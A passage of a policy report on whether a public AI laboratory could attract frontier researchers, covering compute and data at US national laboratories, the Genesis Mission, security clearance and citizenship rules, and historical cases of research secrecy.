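Public machines are far smaller. Lux, which opened to scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in November 2026, has just over 4,000 AMD chips, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. The laboratory gives Lux's peak speed as 20 exaflops (20 billion billion calculations a second) at a precision common in AI work. An H100 reaches about 2 petaflops at that precision, so Lux is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. The table uses similar conversions for the other public machines.

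| Machine | H100-equivalents | Power | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | About 1.1 million | 946 MW | SpaceXAI, Anthropic and others |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | About 1 million | 824 MW | OpenAI |
| El Capitan, Livermore | About 44,000 | About 30 MW | Mainly nuclear-weapons scientists |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | About 16 MW | European scientists in many fields |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | About 10,000 | About 6 MW for the chips alone | Genesis Mission teams, AMD and paying users |
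| Isambard-AI, Bristol | About 5,400 | About 5 MW | Mainly British AI researchers |

The four public machines in the table add up to about 83,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a thirteenth of Colossus 2. Only part of this is available for training AI. Oak Ridge National Laboratory says half of Lux's time goes to the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for AI in science, and the other half to AMD and paying users. The Genesis half is 1.75 million node-hours a year. Each node has eight chips, so this equals about 1,600 chips running all year, or about 4,000 H100s. Companies don't devote whole sites to research either, since they also need chips to serve their customers.

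Governments still own many of the world's fastest supercomputers by the traditional measure, the TOP500 list. El Capitan ranks second on the November 2026 list, behind a Chinese machine, and JUPITER is also near the top, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*. The TOP500 test uses very precise arithmetic, which physicists need for many simulations. AI training mostly uses much less precise arithmetic, so a high rank doesn't mean a machine is good for building frontier models.

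The Energy Department has planned much more computing power for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Its *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes two systems: Equinox, with 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. Solstice would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s. In July 2026 Argonne was looking for partners to help build a centre with 100,000 GPUs, which may be the same project. It wanted private investors to put in at least $6 billion in the first 18 months, according to Smith (2026) in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*.

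The European Union has proposed "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and Britain aims to expand its public AI compute twentyfold by 2030. Even with these expansions, most public sites would have much less computing power than companies already have.

Companies will also have built larger data centres by the time any of these machines opens. The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If this continued, a public machine that matched the largest data centre when the government ordered it would have about a sixth of the largest one's capacity 18 months later. Five respondents to the Georgetown survey doubted that government compute would stay up to date, and this trend seems to support them.

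### Compute per researcher

A public laboratory could still offer each researcher more compute than a company does if it had few enough researchers. If 1,000 OpenAI researchers shared a quarter of the company's Abilene site, each would have 250 H100-equivalents. Both assumptions are guesses, and OpenAI has other sites, so the real figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

| Who shares the machine | H100-equivalents each |
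|---|---|
| 1,000 OpenAI researchers, a quarter of Abilene | 250 |
| 300 public researchers, the Genesis half of Lux | 13 |
| 300 public researchers, all of Lux | 33 |
| 300 public researchers, all of Solstice | About 830 |

Lux wouldn't draw many people away from OpenAI on these numbers, but Solstice might. To match 250 H100-equivalents per researcher, a laboratory with 300 researchers would need 75,000. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the completed Colossus 2 will cost $58 billion and have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or roughly $32,000 for each one. At that price, the laboratory's machine would cost about $2.4 billion. Paying the 300 researchers $1.5 million a year each would cost the same amount over a little more than five years, so chips and salaries would be comparable expenses.

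These averages are most relevant to researchers who run many small experiments, such as those studying how models work internally. A researcher who wants to train the most capable model in the world needs a huge number of chips at once, and would have about four times as many at Abilene as at Solstice. To compete for that researcher, a laboratory would need about $32 billion for a machine the size of Abilene, close to the whole three-year budget suggested for a CERN for AI.

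The Energy Department also isn't planning to reserve Solstice for 300 AI researchers. Its supercomputers serve physicists, chemists, climate scientists and many others, who would object to losing the largest one. If several thousand scientists shared Solstice, each would have less compute than the OpenAI researcher in the example.

### What data do governments hold?

Data may attract some researchers more than compute does. Gelles and colleagues found that researchers had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data than for lack of compute. Governments hold several kinds of data that companies can't easily collect.

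The US national laboratories have large archives of simulations, such as those of the climate or the hot gas inside a fusion reactor. A model trained on them can learn to predict a simulation's result without running it, so an engineer can try many more designs. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads the Genesis Mission, hopes to use simulation data in roughly this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026).

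Governments also pay for X-ray sources, particle accelerators and other experimental facilities that few companies could justify building. Researchers can use measurements from these facilities to design materials and drugs, and to check whether a model trained on simulations makes accurate predictions about the real world. Records of how the machines behave are also useful. Northeastern University is developing an assistant to tune an instrument that separates rare isotopes, which could save researchers hundreds of hours a year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*.

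The weapons laboratories hold results from more than a thousand American nuclear tests, along with bomb designs and the software that simulates explosions. Scientists use these to maintain the weapons without testing them, and the same knowledge helps officials judge whether a commercial chatbot reveals nuclear secrets. Both kinds of work require a security clearance, and a company can't easily do the second by itself because most of its staff don't know the secrets.

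Public health systems have medical records for tens of millions of people, which could help researchers predict who will fall ill or notice a drug's rare side effects. But patients and doctors have a say in how governments use these records. In 2025 NHS England paused work on Foresight, a model trained on records covering about 57 million people, after family doctors' representatives objected. So a public employer can't necessarily promise its researchers access to the health data it holds.

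Most of this data would do little to improve a general frontier model. Developers train such models mainly on text, code and practice problems whose answers a computer can check. A fusion archive is largely tables of numbers about one physical system, and learning to predict them doesn't teach a model to write software or summarise a contract. Medical records contain plenty of text, but a company couldn't safely train a public chatbot on them or on weapons secrets, because the chatbot might reveal patients' details or the secrets.

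The practice problems are a possible exception. A laboratory's simulators could score thousands of reactor or battery designs proposed by an AI system, and a developer could use the scores to train the system to reason better about engineering. The benefit to the system's other abilities is uncertain, but companies that want to build AI scientists would probably be interested.

Gil also says that getting a dataset "AI-ready" takes much more work than offering it for download. Laboratory teams have prepared hundreds of datasets so far, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A frontier researcher who moved to a laboratory for its data might spend her first year helping to clean them.

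### The Genesis Mission after a year

The Genesis Mission centres on an online platform that connects the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories with universities and companies. Scientists sign in once, choose a commercial AI model, and can use it with laboratory datasets and simulation tools. They can also build their own tools and connect them to the platform.

Officials demonstrated the platform in July 2026 with a recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. By then the department had allocated $250 million among 278 teams, an average of about $900,000 per team, which is less than OpenAI's average stock award for one employee. In October the department gave another $159 million to 12 larger projects, including one on rare-earth metals and one that will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold.

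About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the programme, and companies have promised $2.5 billion. The companies' share consists of compute, access to models and similar contributions, so its value depends partly on how they price their own products.

Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft from November would limit the department's spending on Genesis to about $468 million. If the department spent all of that on chips and buildings at the same unit cost as Colossus 2, it would get around 15,000 H100-equivalents. Gil says a lack of funding is limiting the programme.

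The results so far are mostly new partnerships, projects and equipment. In one early technical result, Oak Ridge scientists used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that rewrites code and tests the new versions, to speed up software on the Frontier supercomputer. Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist at the lab, estimates that some tasks that might have taken months or even years took days, according to MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*. Experts still had to check the code. It's too early to know whether the programme will reach its goal of doubling scientific productivity.

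Genesis is also not designed to draw frontier researchers out of companies. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Gil complains that people focus too much on the AI and forget that it is "AI for something". He wants physicists and engineers to work out what AI means for their own fields. Most of them will use models that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic built, and researchers who would rather build models still have good reason to work for those companies.

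### Access without a new employer

Companies can already use much of what a public laboratory offers. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at three weapons laboratories to use. Within the limits of secrecy, OpenAI's researchers could learn how well their model handled nuclear physics without leaving their jobs. Google got its system onto the Frontier supercomputer in a similar way.

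AMD has gone further with Lux, supplying most of the hardware and part of the money in return for using part of the machine for its own development and testing. Other companies can pay to run private projects on Lux for six months to five years. Argonne is asking companies whether they want to reserve capacity at its planned centre.

Teams that receive Genesis money usually keep the rights to their inventions, while the government gets permission to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. A company can therefore work with laboratory scientists and use their data while owning what it invents. This is good for spreading useful science, but it gives the company's researchers even less reason to become public employees.

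AlphaFold shows that researchers may have little need for a government job to benefit from public data. Google DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a free collection of protein structures measured over about fifty years, many at publicly funded X-ray sources. Nobody at DeepMind had to join a government laboratory to use the data. The company later gave other scientists a great deal in return by releasing predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

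The partnerships might even strengthen the companies. Laboratory scientists find where a model fails at difficult physics, and the developer can use these findings to improve the next version. Many scientists also get used to one company's tools. These benefits are probably small compared with those of the companies' own research, but the companies don't lose any staff to get them.

### When would exclusive access matter?

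A government could try to attract researchers by reserving its data and machines for public employees. This would work only if researchers wanted data or machines that they couldn't get or adequately replace at a company. Fusion data might attract somebody who wanted to spend her career on fusion, but she probably wasn't going to train the next frontier model anyway, so hiring her would do little to slow the race.

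Access to classified weapons data depends on having a clearance and a need for the information, not on who employs the researcher. A company can have cleared staff and work under contract, so researchers don't have to change employers even to use this data. To make them move, the government would have to ban such contracts, and it would then lose the companies' help with classified work.

Closing off the unclassified data would harm science much more. Universities lead most of the projects chosen in July, and a rule that admitted only laboratory employees would exclude both them and the companies. The programme could also lose much of the $2.5 billion companies have promised, including the AI models that make the platform worth using. If governments had kept protein structures to themselves, DeepMind couldn't have built AlphaFold as it did. Other countries might also respond by closing their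 archives to Americans.

Losing access to government scientific data would barely affect the frontier companies, which built their current models without most of it. It would do far more harm to research on batteries or cancer than to the development of general AI.

Governments can offer researchers exclusive access to unreleased models from several competing developers without taking anything away from science. The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test models from these developers, sometimes before release. A researcher at Anthropic can't normally examine OpenAI's unreleased models this way, no matter how much computing power she has. For someone who studies how frontier systems fail, this access may be a better reason to take a public job than a supercomputer. It is less likely to attract the people who most want to build those systems.

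## Who could pass the security rules, and who would accept them?

How much a public laboratory's security rules would limit its hiring would depend on the work. The AI Security Institute has told applicants that it may be able to hire people of any nationality. A US laboratory doing classified research would need nearly all its researchers to be American citizens.

### Eight months of checks

A researcher needs a federal agency or an approved contractor to sponsor her for a US security clearance, according to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained* (2026). She then fills in a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, finances, drug use, foreign travel, and relatives and friends abroad. Investigators check her answers against official records. They may also interview people who know her, and some applicants have to take a polygraph (lie-detector) test, according to AI Frontiers' *Can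 the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Officials called adjudicators then decide whether to trust her with secrets.

A first Top Secret clearance for defence contractors' staff takes 243 days on average, according to figures reported in September 2026 by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site. The paperwork takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. The Department of Energy grants its own clearances. *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (ClearanceJobs, 2025) explains that the department's Q clearance is roughly equal to Top Secret. The average for the department's contractors was 187 days in one month of 2025 and 153 in another, according to minutes from NISPPAC (2026), a committee that advises the government on contractors' security. Those averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases, so they aren't directly comparable with the 243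 days.

Officials also quote much shorter times. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives 60 days for Top Secret-level investigations, but that figure covers only the middle stage and again excludes the slowest tenth of cases. A researcher who studied in two countries and has family in a third could easily be in that tenth.

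If AI methods improve at the rate RAND gave, they would become about twice as efficient during an eight-month wait. A recruit could do unclassified work in the meantime, or stay at her company. Contractors told NISPPAC that getting a new secure facility accredited takes 12 to 18 months.

The checks themselves turn few people away. Perry Russell-Hunter, who runs the Department of War's hearings office for clearance disputes, told NISPPAC that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. His figure covers only people whom an employer chose to sponsor, and employers have little reason to sponsor somebody who looks likely to fail, so it may not hold for frontier researchers.

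After someone is approved, automated systems keep searching records for signs of trouble. This continuous vetting has largely replaced fresh investigations every five years or so.

Britain puts more weight on residence. Applicants for its Security Check normally need to have lived in the country for the past five years. For Developed Vetting, which gives regular access to top-secret material, they normally need ten. An American who moved to London to join a public laboratory might therefore wait years before she could see its most secret work. Some posts are also open only to British citizens.

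### The citizenship rule

Under Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, only US citizens are eligible for a full clearance. An agency can give a foreigner with special expertise limited access to a particular project. But it can show her only secrets that the United States would release to her own country, and it must be able to investigate the last ten years of her life. The exception doesn't extend to Top Secret material. (Los Alamos, which admitted a whole team of British citizens, was more flexible.)

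A Canadian researcher might qualify for narrow access under this exception, but a Chinese citizen almost certainly wouldn't, because the US government won't release the relevant secrets to the Chinese government.

Naturalised citizens can apply like anyone else, but adjudicators consider whether a foreign government could put pressure on them through relatives abroad. Becoming a citizen lets a Chinese-born researcher apply, but having parents in China may still count against her.

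### What the national laboratories allow

Unclassified work doesn't require a clearance, but the laboratories have nationality rules for it. Since 15 April 2025, federal law has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia (Ambrose, 2024). The law, now codified at 10 U.S.C. § 6222, exempts permanent residents of the United States. The energy secretary can waive the ban for an individual, but must certify to Congress 30 days beforehand that admitting the person serves national security and won't reveal classified information.

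The ban applied to existing users as well as new ones. In its *Communication to the LANSCE User Community*, Los Alamos announced that it would withdraw physical and online access from already approved users who were citizens of the four countries.

The defence act of December 2025 mainly moved this existing ban to a different part of the code, although The Washington Times (2025) reported that the act contained new restrictions on people from these countries.

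The other 14 national laboratories can still admit Chinese citizens. The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order issued in March, lets them work there for up to two years at a time after a risk review. If the work involves a technology on the department's restricted list, an under secretary or a delegate normally has to approve it. Without a waiver, a Chinese citizen can't directly supervise a contractor's employee who holds a clearance, so a laboratory that mixed open and secret work couldn't easily put its best foreign researcher in charge.

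The Washington Free Beacon (2026) reports that Representative Pat Harrigan's GATE Act would extend the restrictions to all 17 laboratories and add Cuba to the list of countries. A 2025 Senate version exempts permanent residents (U.S. Congress, 2025). Harrigan introduced his bill in August 2026, and AIP's tracking page, *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no co-sponsors and no action since.

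Supporters of stricter rules point to Chinese law. According to MeriTalk, Paul Dabbar, a former Energy Department under secretary, said that the law obliges Chinese citizens to give the state information on demand, and that the department's rules at the time left laboratory staff too much discretion. The risk is real, but the weapons laboratories' ban is a crude response. It keeps out a Chinese citizen without a green card but not one who has a green card, even if both have parents in Shanghai.

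### Where do the researchers come from?

The figure of 47% for top AI researchers with first degrees from China overstates the problem for an American laboratory because it includes researchers working around the world. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) provide better evidence in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They sampled 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference that accepted about a fifth of submissions. Among those working at US institutions, 27% had first degrees from China and 31% from the United States.

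KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that the Chinese share at US organisations had reached 38% by 2022. A stricter definition gives a much lower figure. China Banking News reports that among the "most elite" 0.5% of researchers in 2019, only 10% had first degrees from China, compared with 35% from the United States and 12% from India.

| Group | Who counts as "top" | First degree from China |
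|---|---|---|
| All countries, 2019 | Authors of accepted NeurIPS papers | 29% |
| US institutions, 2019 | Authors of accepted NeurIPS papers | 27% |
| US organisations, 2022 | Authors of accepted NeurIPS papers | 38% |
| All countries, 2019 | The "most elite" 0.5% | 10% |

Most frontier companies now publish little of their best work, so conference papers are poor evidence of who trains their models. All these studies also infer a person's origin from the country of their first degree, which does not show their current citizenship.

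Many of the Chinese-born researchers have had time to become US citizens. Sheehan and Zhuang followed the 100 people in their sample who had studied in China and were at US institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. They don't report how many were US citizens or had green cards, the information a laboratory would need most.

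Although only ten went to China, one of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download. If a centralised project closed the companies and then refused to clear their Chinese staff, some of those people would probably join a foreign competitor. A public laboratory that left the companies open would do less damage because the people it turned away could keep their jobs, but they would also keep contributing to the race.

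### How a pool of 100 shrinks

Suppose a classified US laboratory tries to recruit from 100 frontier researchers at American companies. The percentages below are invented for illustration because nobody has measured the real ones.

| Step | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens | 35 | 50 | 70 |
| Share of citizens who get a clearance | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Citizens with a clearance | 21 | 40 | About 67 |
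| Share of those who accept the job | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Recruits | About 2 | 10 | About 27 |

In the middle case, an unclassified laboratory that could hire anyone would get 25 recruits instead of 10, if foreigners were as willing as citizens. A classified laboratory that persuaded every eligible person would get 40. On these assumptions, willingness limits recruitment more than eligibility does, and faster clearances alone wouldn't help much.

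At the middle rate, hiring 300 people would require a pool of 3,000, which is three times the highest estimate Reuters gathered. Even the optimistic case would require about 1,100. A classified laboratory of 300 people would have to train many of its own researchers or accept people from outside the frontier companies.

### What a cleared researcher agrees to

A clearance affects life outside work. Holders generally have to report foreign trips in advance, and they must report close, continuing relationships with foreign citizens. For an AI researcher, these may include flatmates, former supervisors and a spouse's family. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence also agree to let officials review anything they write that might touch on it, even after they leave. These reviews could hurt recruitment for the same reason that the end of publication at CAISI could.

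The workplace would be stricter too. Anne Neuberger, a former chief risk officer at the National Security Agency, told AI Frontiers that after Edward Snowden's leaks the agency had to recognise "that trusted insiders could pose real threats". It began monitoring staff closely and required two people to approve sensitive actions. Location could also put people off. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, thought top engineers would sooner join a start-up than move to rural North Dakota. A government could avoid that problem by building near San Francisco, but it would still have to monitor staff.

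Some Chinese-born citizens who could get a security clearance may not want to apply. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Prosecutors had charged several Chinese researchers in the preceding years, and many of the cases collapsed. Applicants for a clearance would have to give the same government a detailed account of their families and travel.

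### Anthropic and the Department of War

The clearest recent test of attitudes to military work came in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models to be available for "any lawful use", but the company insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump announced on 27 February that the government would cancel Anthropic's contract, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk on 5 March, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*.

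Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, said the department worried that somebody could subvert the models' loyalties and cause sabotage during an operation. The department also argued on principle that the law should set the limits on what the armed forces do, and that a supplier shouldn't add its own. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI took Anthropic's side, signing an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, that urged their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned over the company's agreement with the department. She said that AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation deserved more deliberation.

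Evidence also suggests that most AI staff would tolerate military work. OpenAI kept its agreement, adding wording that it said ruled out domestic surveillance, and the great majority of its employees stayed. When CSET surveyed AI professionals at US companies in 2020, most felt neutral or positive about Pentagon-funded projects. Anthropic had been willing to sell to the military and objected only to certain uses.

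Signing a letter is much easier than turning down a job, and the signers weren't a random sample, so the dispute can't show how many researchers would refuse government work. It does suggest that many care what a government would do with their models. A public laboratory could reassure them with a charter that ruled out particular uses. But an administration that had just punished a company for insisting on two exceptions would be unlikely to accept the same exceptions from its own employees.

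Other researchers would welcome military work because they want the United States to beat China. A classified laboratory would recruit them more easily, but they would probably be the least interested in using it to slow the race.

### Ways to let more people in

The simplest remedy is to keep the laboratory unclassified. It could then hire foreigners, let people publish and skip most of the eight-month wait, although the GATE Act would be an obstacle if it passed. Foreign spies could enter an unclassified laboratory more easily than a classified one. But the companies already employ many of the same people without clearances, so moving them to an open campus wouldn't necessarily make theft easier than it is now. The risk would grow if the campus held the secrets of several companies.

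Under tiered access, the strictest rules would apply only to people whose work requires them. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of how to protect models, told AI Frontiers that the highest of its five security levels would apply only to small groups, because most work doesn't require direct access to a frontier model's full weights. In the middle case above, 25 of the 100 researchers would be willing to join, and 10 of those 25 could get clearances. If only a fifth of the jobs required a clearance, the laboratory could hire all 25.

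This arrangement protects weights much better than ideas. A researcher who never touches the weights can still remember how her team trained the model. The laboratory could hide more from her, but she would then be less useful. Colleagues might also resent a system that uses citizenship to decide who can attend important meetings.

Interim approval would shorten the wait. According to the Performance Accountability Council, about 80% of people in the vetting system can start work after a preliminary decision, which officials base on clean forms, fingerprints and a few quick checks. That figure comes from incomplete data and includes many low-risk jobs, so it would probably be lower for AI researchers with foreign ties. The government aims, by the end of fiscal 2028, to make these decisions within 45 days for most high-risk posts. But someone may start work before investigators find a problem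 in their past.

LawAI recommends faster clearances, standards that vary with the risk of the job, and a reserve of pre-cleared researchers. Clearing people in advance saves time without skipping any checks, but researchers would have to go through the process for a job they might never take.

None of this gives foreign citizens access to classified information. Congress would have to speed up naturalisation for that. Permanent residents usually wait five years before they can apply, and Chinese and Indian researchers may first wait years for permanent residence. A special provision already lets people who make an extraordinary contribution to national security become citizens sooner, but it is limited to five people a year. Congress could raise the limit to 100, which would cover a good part of the frontier workforce.

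Some of them would decline, since China doesn't recognise dual citizenship and a new American would need a visa to visit her parents. Those who accepted would be eligible for clearances sooner, but investigators still couldn't check much of their earlier lives in China, and their relatives there would be as exposed to pressure as before.

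## Do secrecy rules keep know-how in, and what do they cost research?

A clearance lets a researcher learn secrets. Other rules determine which information is secret, and what she may do with it after she leaves.

### Which secrecy laws could reach AI?

US presidents set the rules for ordinary classification by executive order. The main order, which President Obama signed in 2009, covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. A public laboratory could classify its own AI research under this order, and an agency could classify work that a company did for it under contract, but neither could classify what OpenAI discovers with its own money. Officials normally have to set a date for declassification, usually within ten years and at most 25.

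Atomic energy law goes much further. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, Congress carried the Manhattan Project's controls into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and called the protected information Restricted Data. The category covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to generate energy. Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works for a private company and has never seen a government document. It stays secret until officials declassify it.

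This law could cover an AI system that had learned to design nuclear bombs, but not a better way to train chatbots, however dangerous the chatbots were. Congress would have to create a similar category for AI, and the courts might reject it on free-speech grounds. They have never settled how far even the atomic law can restrict speech. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

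The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the Patent Office order an applicant to keep an invention secret, and it can already apply to private AI research. Orders last a year, but officials can renew them and applicants can appeal. They are rare in peacetime. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, counts 1,171 among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015. An AI company can avoid an order by not applying for a patent, and it already has good reason not to apply if it wants to hide a training method from rivals.

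The remaining rules depend on what a researcher has signed. People with clearances promise never to reveal classified information, and some must also submit their writing for review. Both duties continue after they leave the job. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he hadn't submitted, although the government didn't claim it contained secrets. A researcher who left a classified AI laboratory would still have these duties at her next job, but one who left an unclassified laboratory generally wouldn't.

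### A private company inside the atomic rules

In 1968 the physicist Keith Brueckner attended a fusion conference in the Soviet Union for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the US nuclear programme. He came home excited about using lasers to produce fusion, but the AEC wasn't interested. According to Scienceline, which draws on the historian Alex Wellerstein, Brueckner studied the idea with Pentagon money and then took it to Keeve Siegel, a physicist turned entrepreneur.

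The lasers would squeeze a pellet of fuel until its atoms fused, and some of the physics is the same as in a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Classification Bulletin WNP-28* (1969) already required officials to treat classified laser information as Restricted Data if it revealed the use of lasers in atomic weapons. Brueckner recalled in an interview held by the American Institute of Physics going to AEC headquarters to tell the director of classification about the work. Siegel's company needed the AEC's approval to continue. Bryan Siebert, a former head of classification at the Energy Department, told the Federation of American Scientists he remembered that the government considered some of the company's technology classified.

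Secrecy didn't stop Siegel's firm from pursuing laser fusion. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the firm set up KMS Fusion in 1971. On 1 May 1974, KMS Fusion produced the first neutrons from laser fusion in the United States, ahead of the government's laboratories. Soon afterwards, it began sending proposals to the Atomic Energy Commission.

So the government controlled who could learn about this research even though it did not employ the researchers. If the only aim is to stop know-how from spreading, a law like this can achieve much of what a public laboratory would.

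The law also kept some results secret for a long time. Parts of Livermore's laser fusion research stayed classified until December 1993, and researchers in Japan, Germany and elsewhere got a detailed look only then, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994). But Livermore had the most powerful fusion laser in the world, so outsiders couldn't easily repeat its experiments, whereas several AI companies have enough chips to repeat one another's experiments.

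AI research would also be harder than nuclear research to divide into secret and open work. In 1972 the AEC told anyone developing ways to separate isotopes, a step in making bomb material, to notify it once a process had worked, which is a fairly clear event. An AI team makes hundreds of small changes to its training methods, and officials would struggle to say which of them should be secret.

### What GCHQ kept and what it lost

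Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, kept a major discovery in cryptography secret for more than twenty years but still lost its lead. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In January 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ wrote a classified paper arguing that this step was unnecessary. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, reportedly in a single evening, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

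Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in 1976. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced a method like Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ was therefore ahead by nearly seven years on the idea and by between two and four on the methods. It didn't acknowledge the work until 1997.

The secrecy rules did what they could reasonably do, but they couldn't stop other clever people from thinking about the same problem. As far as anyone knows, the people who knew the secret kept it, and the outsiders didn't get it from them.

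GCHQ's secrecy may also have slowed its own work. GCHQ took nearly four years to get from Ellis's idea to Cocks's method, while the MIT group found its method within a year of Diffie and Hellman's paper. The difference may be because hardly anyone was able to work on Ellis's problem while it was secret, but this is only one case, and the groups differed in other ways.

The US government also tried to restrain outside cryptographers. In 1978 it put a secrecy order on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, then withdrew the order within months after protests. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a US House committee report, examined secrecy orders, public cryptography and Restricted Data together, three years after the MIT method became public.

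### Eleven thousand secret inventions

Gross's study of patents in the Second World War measures both how well secrecy contained know-how and how much it hindered research. From July 1940 the Patent Office could order applicants to keep inventions secret, and from 1941 anyone who disobeyed risked up to two years in prison. The Patent Office issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one application in 25. In radar, they covered 38% of the applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents. The government cancelled nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945, leaving fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear inventions.

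Gross found 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because most of them stayed secret after 1945.

To test whether the orders worked, he listed 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war, nearly 100 of them from secret patents. He then tracked all 1,143 through other patents and a huge collection of scanned books. The words from secret patents showed no unusual growth compared with the other new words until 1945, when their use jumped. The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view, although wartime censorship may have helped, and counting printed words can't detect designs stolen by spies.

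The harm to research is harder to measure because officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, and later inventors would have cited those more often anyway. Gross got around this by using the programme's sudden end, which meant that an invention from 1940 could have spent five years under an order, but one from 1945 only a few months. He compared secret patents with open ones of the same type and year, then checked whether the early secret patents had done worse by that comparison than the late ones.

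Among patent holders without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The difference appeared in inventions filed three to four years afterwards and then faded, so secrecy seems to have prevented one generation of improvements without suppressing the ideas permanently. Gross found no such loss among the government's research contractors, and none that he could detect when he combined the two groups. Contractors may have fared differently because they could ask permission to share secret inventions, particularly with military suppliers, but they also differed from typical firms in other ways.

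Firms with a large share of secret patent applications in a field were also less likely to patent in it after the war. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and came mostly from small firms and firms without government contracts. The chemical company Du Pont listed almost none of the new terms from secret patents in its 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but about 10% of other new chemical terms.

Some of these firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. The fields with the most secrecy orders were also growing quickly before and after the war, so the total effect on American invention may have been small.

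Secrecy could reduce follow-on inventions without doing much to slow the leaders of the AI race. In Gross's data, the loss fell mostly on small firms outside the government's research programme, and large firms suffered relatively little. A secret AI laboratory could easily have the same effect. The leading companies do their own research and could manage without the laboratory's results, while universities and start-ups, which rely more on what others publish, would fall further behind.

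### Scientists cut off in 1914

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied a much broader loss of access. When the First World War began, foreign journals arrived late and international conferences collapsed. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its allies.

The study covers university scientists around the world and 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. After 1914, the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to domestic work. Citations to the enemy's older papers didn't fall in this way, so scientists probably cited less of the new work because they didn't know about it, rather than out of patriotism.

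To measure how this affected research, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on leading work from the other camp, such as American biochemists, with scientists who had relied on leading work from home, such as American biologists. The results imply that the biochemists published about 30% fewer papers a year than if they had kept pace with the biologists. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%, and the most productive scientists lost the most. The affected scientists also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations. The results held when the study left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons.

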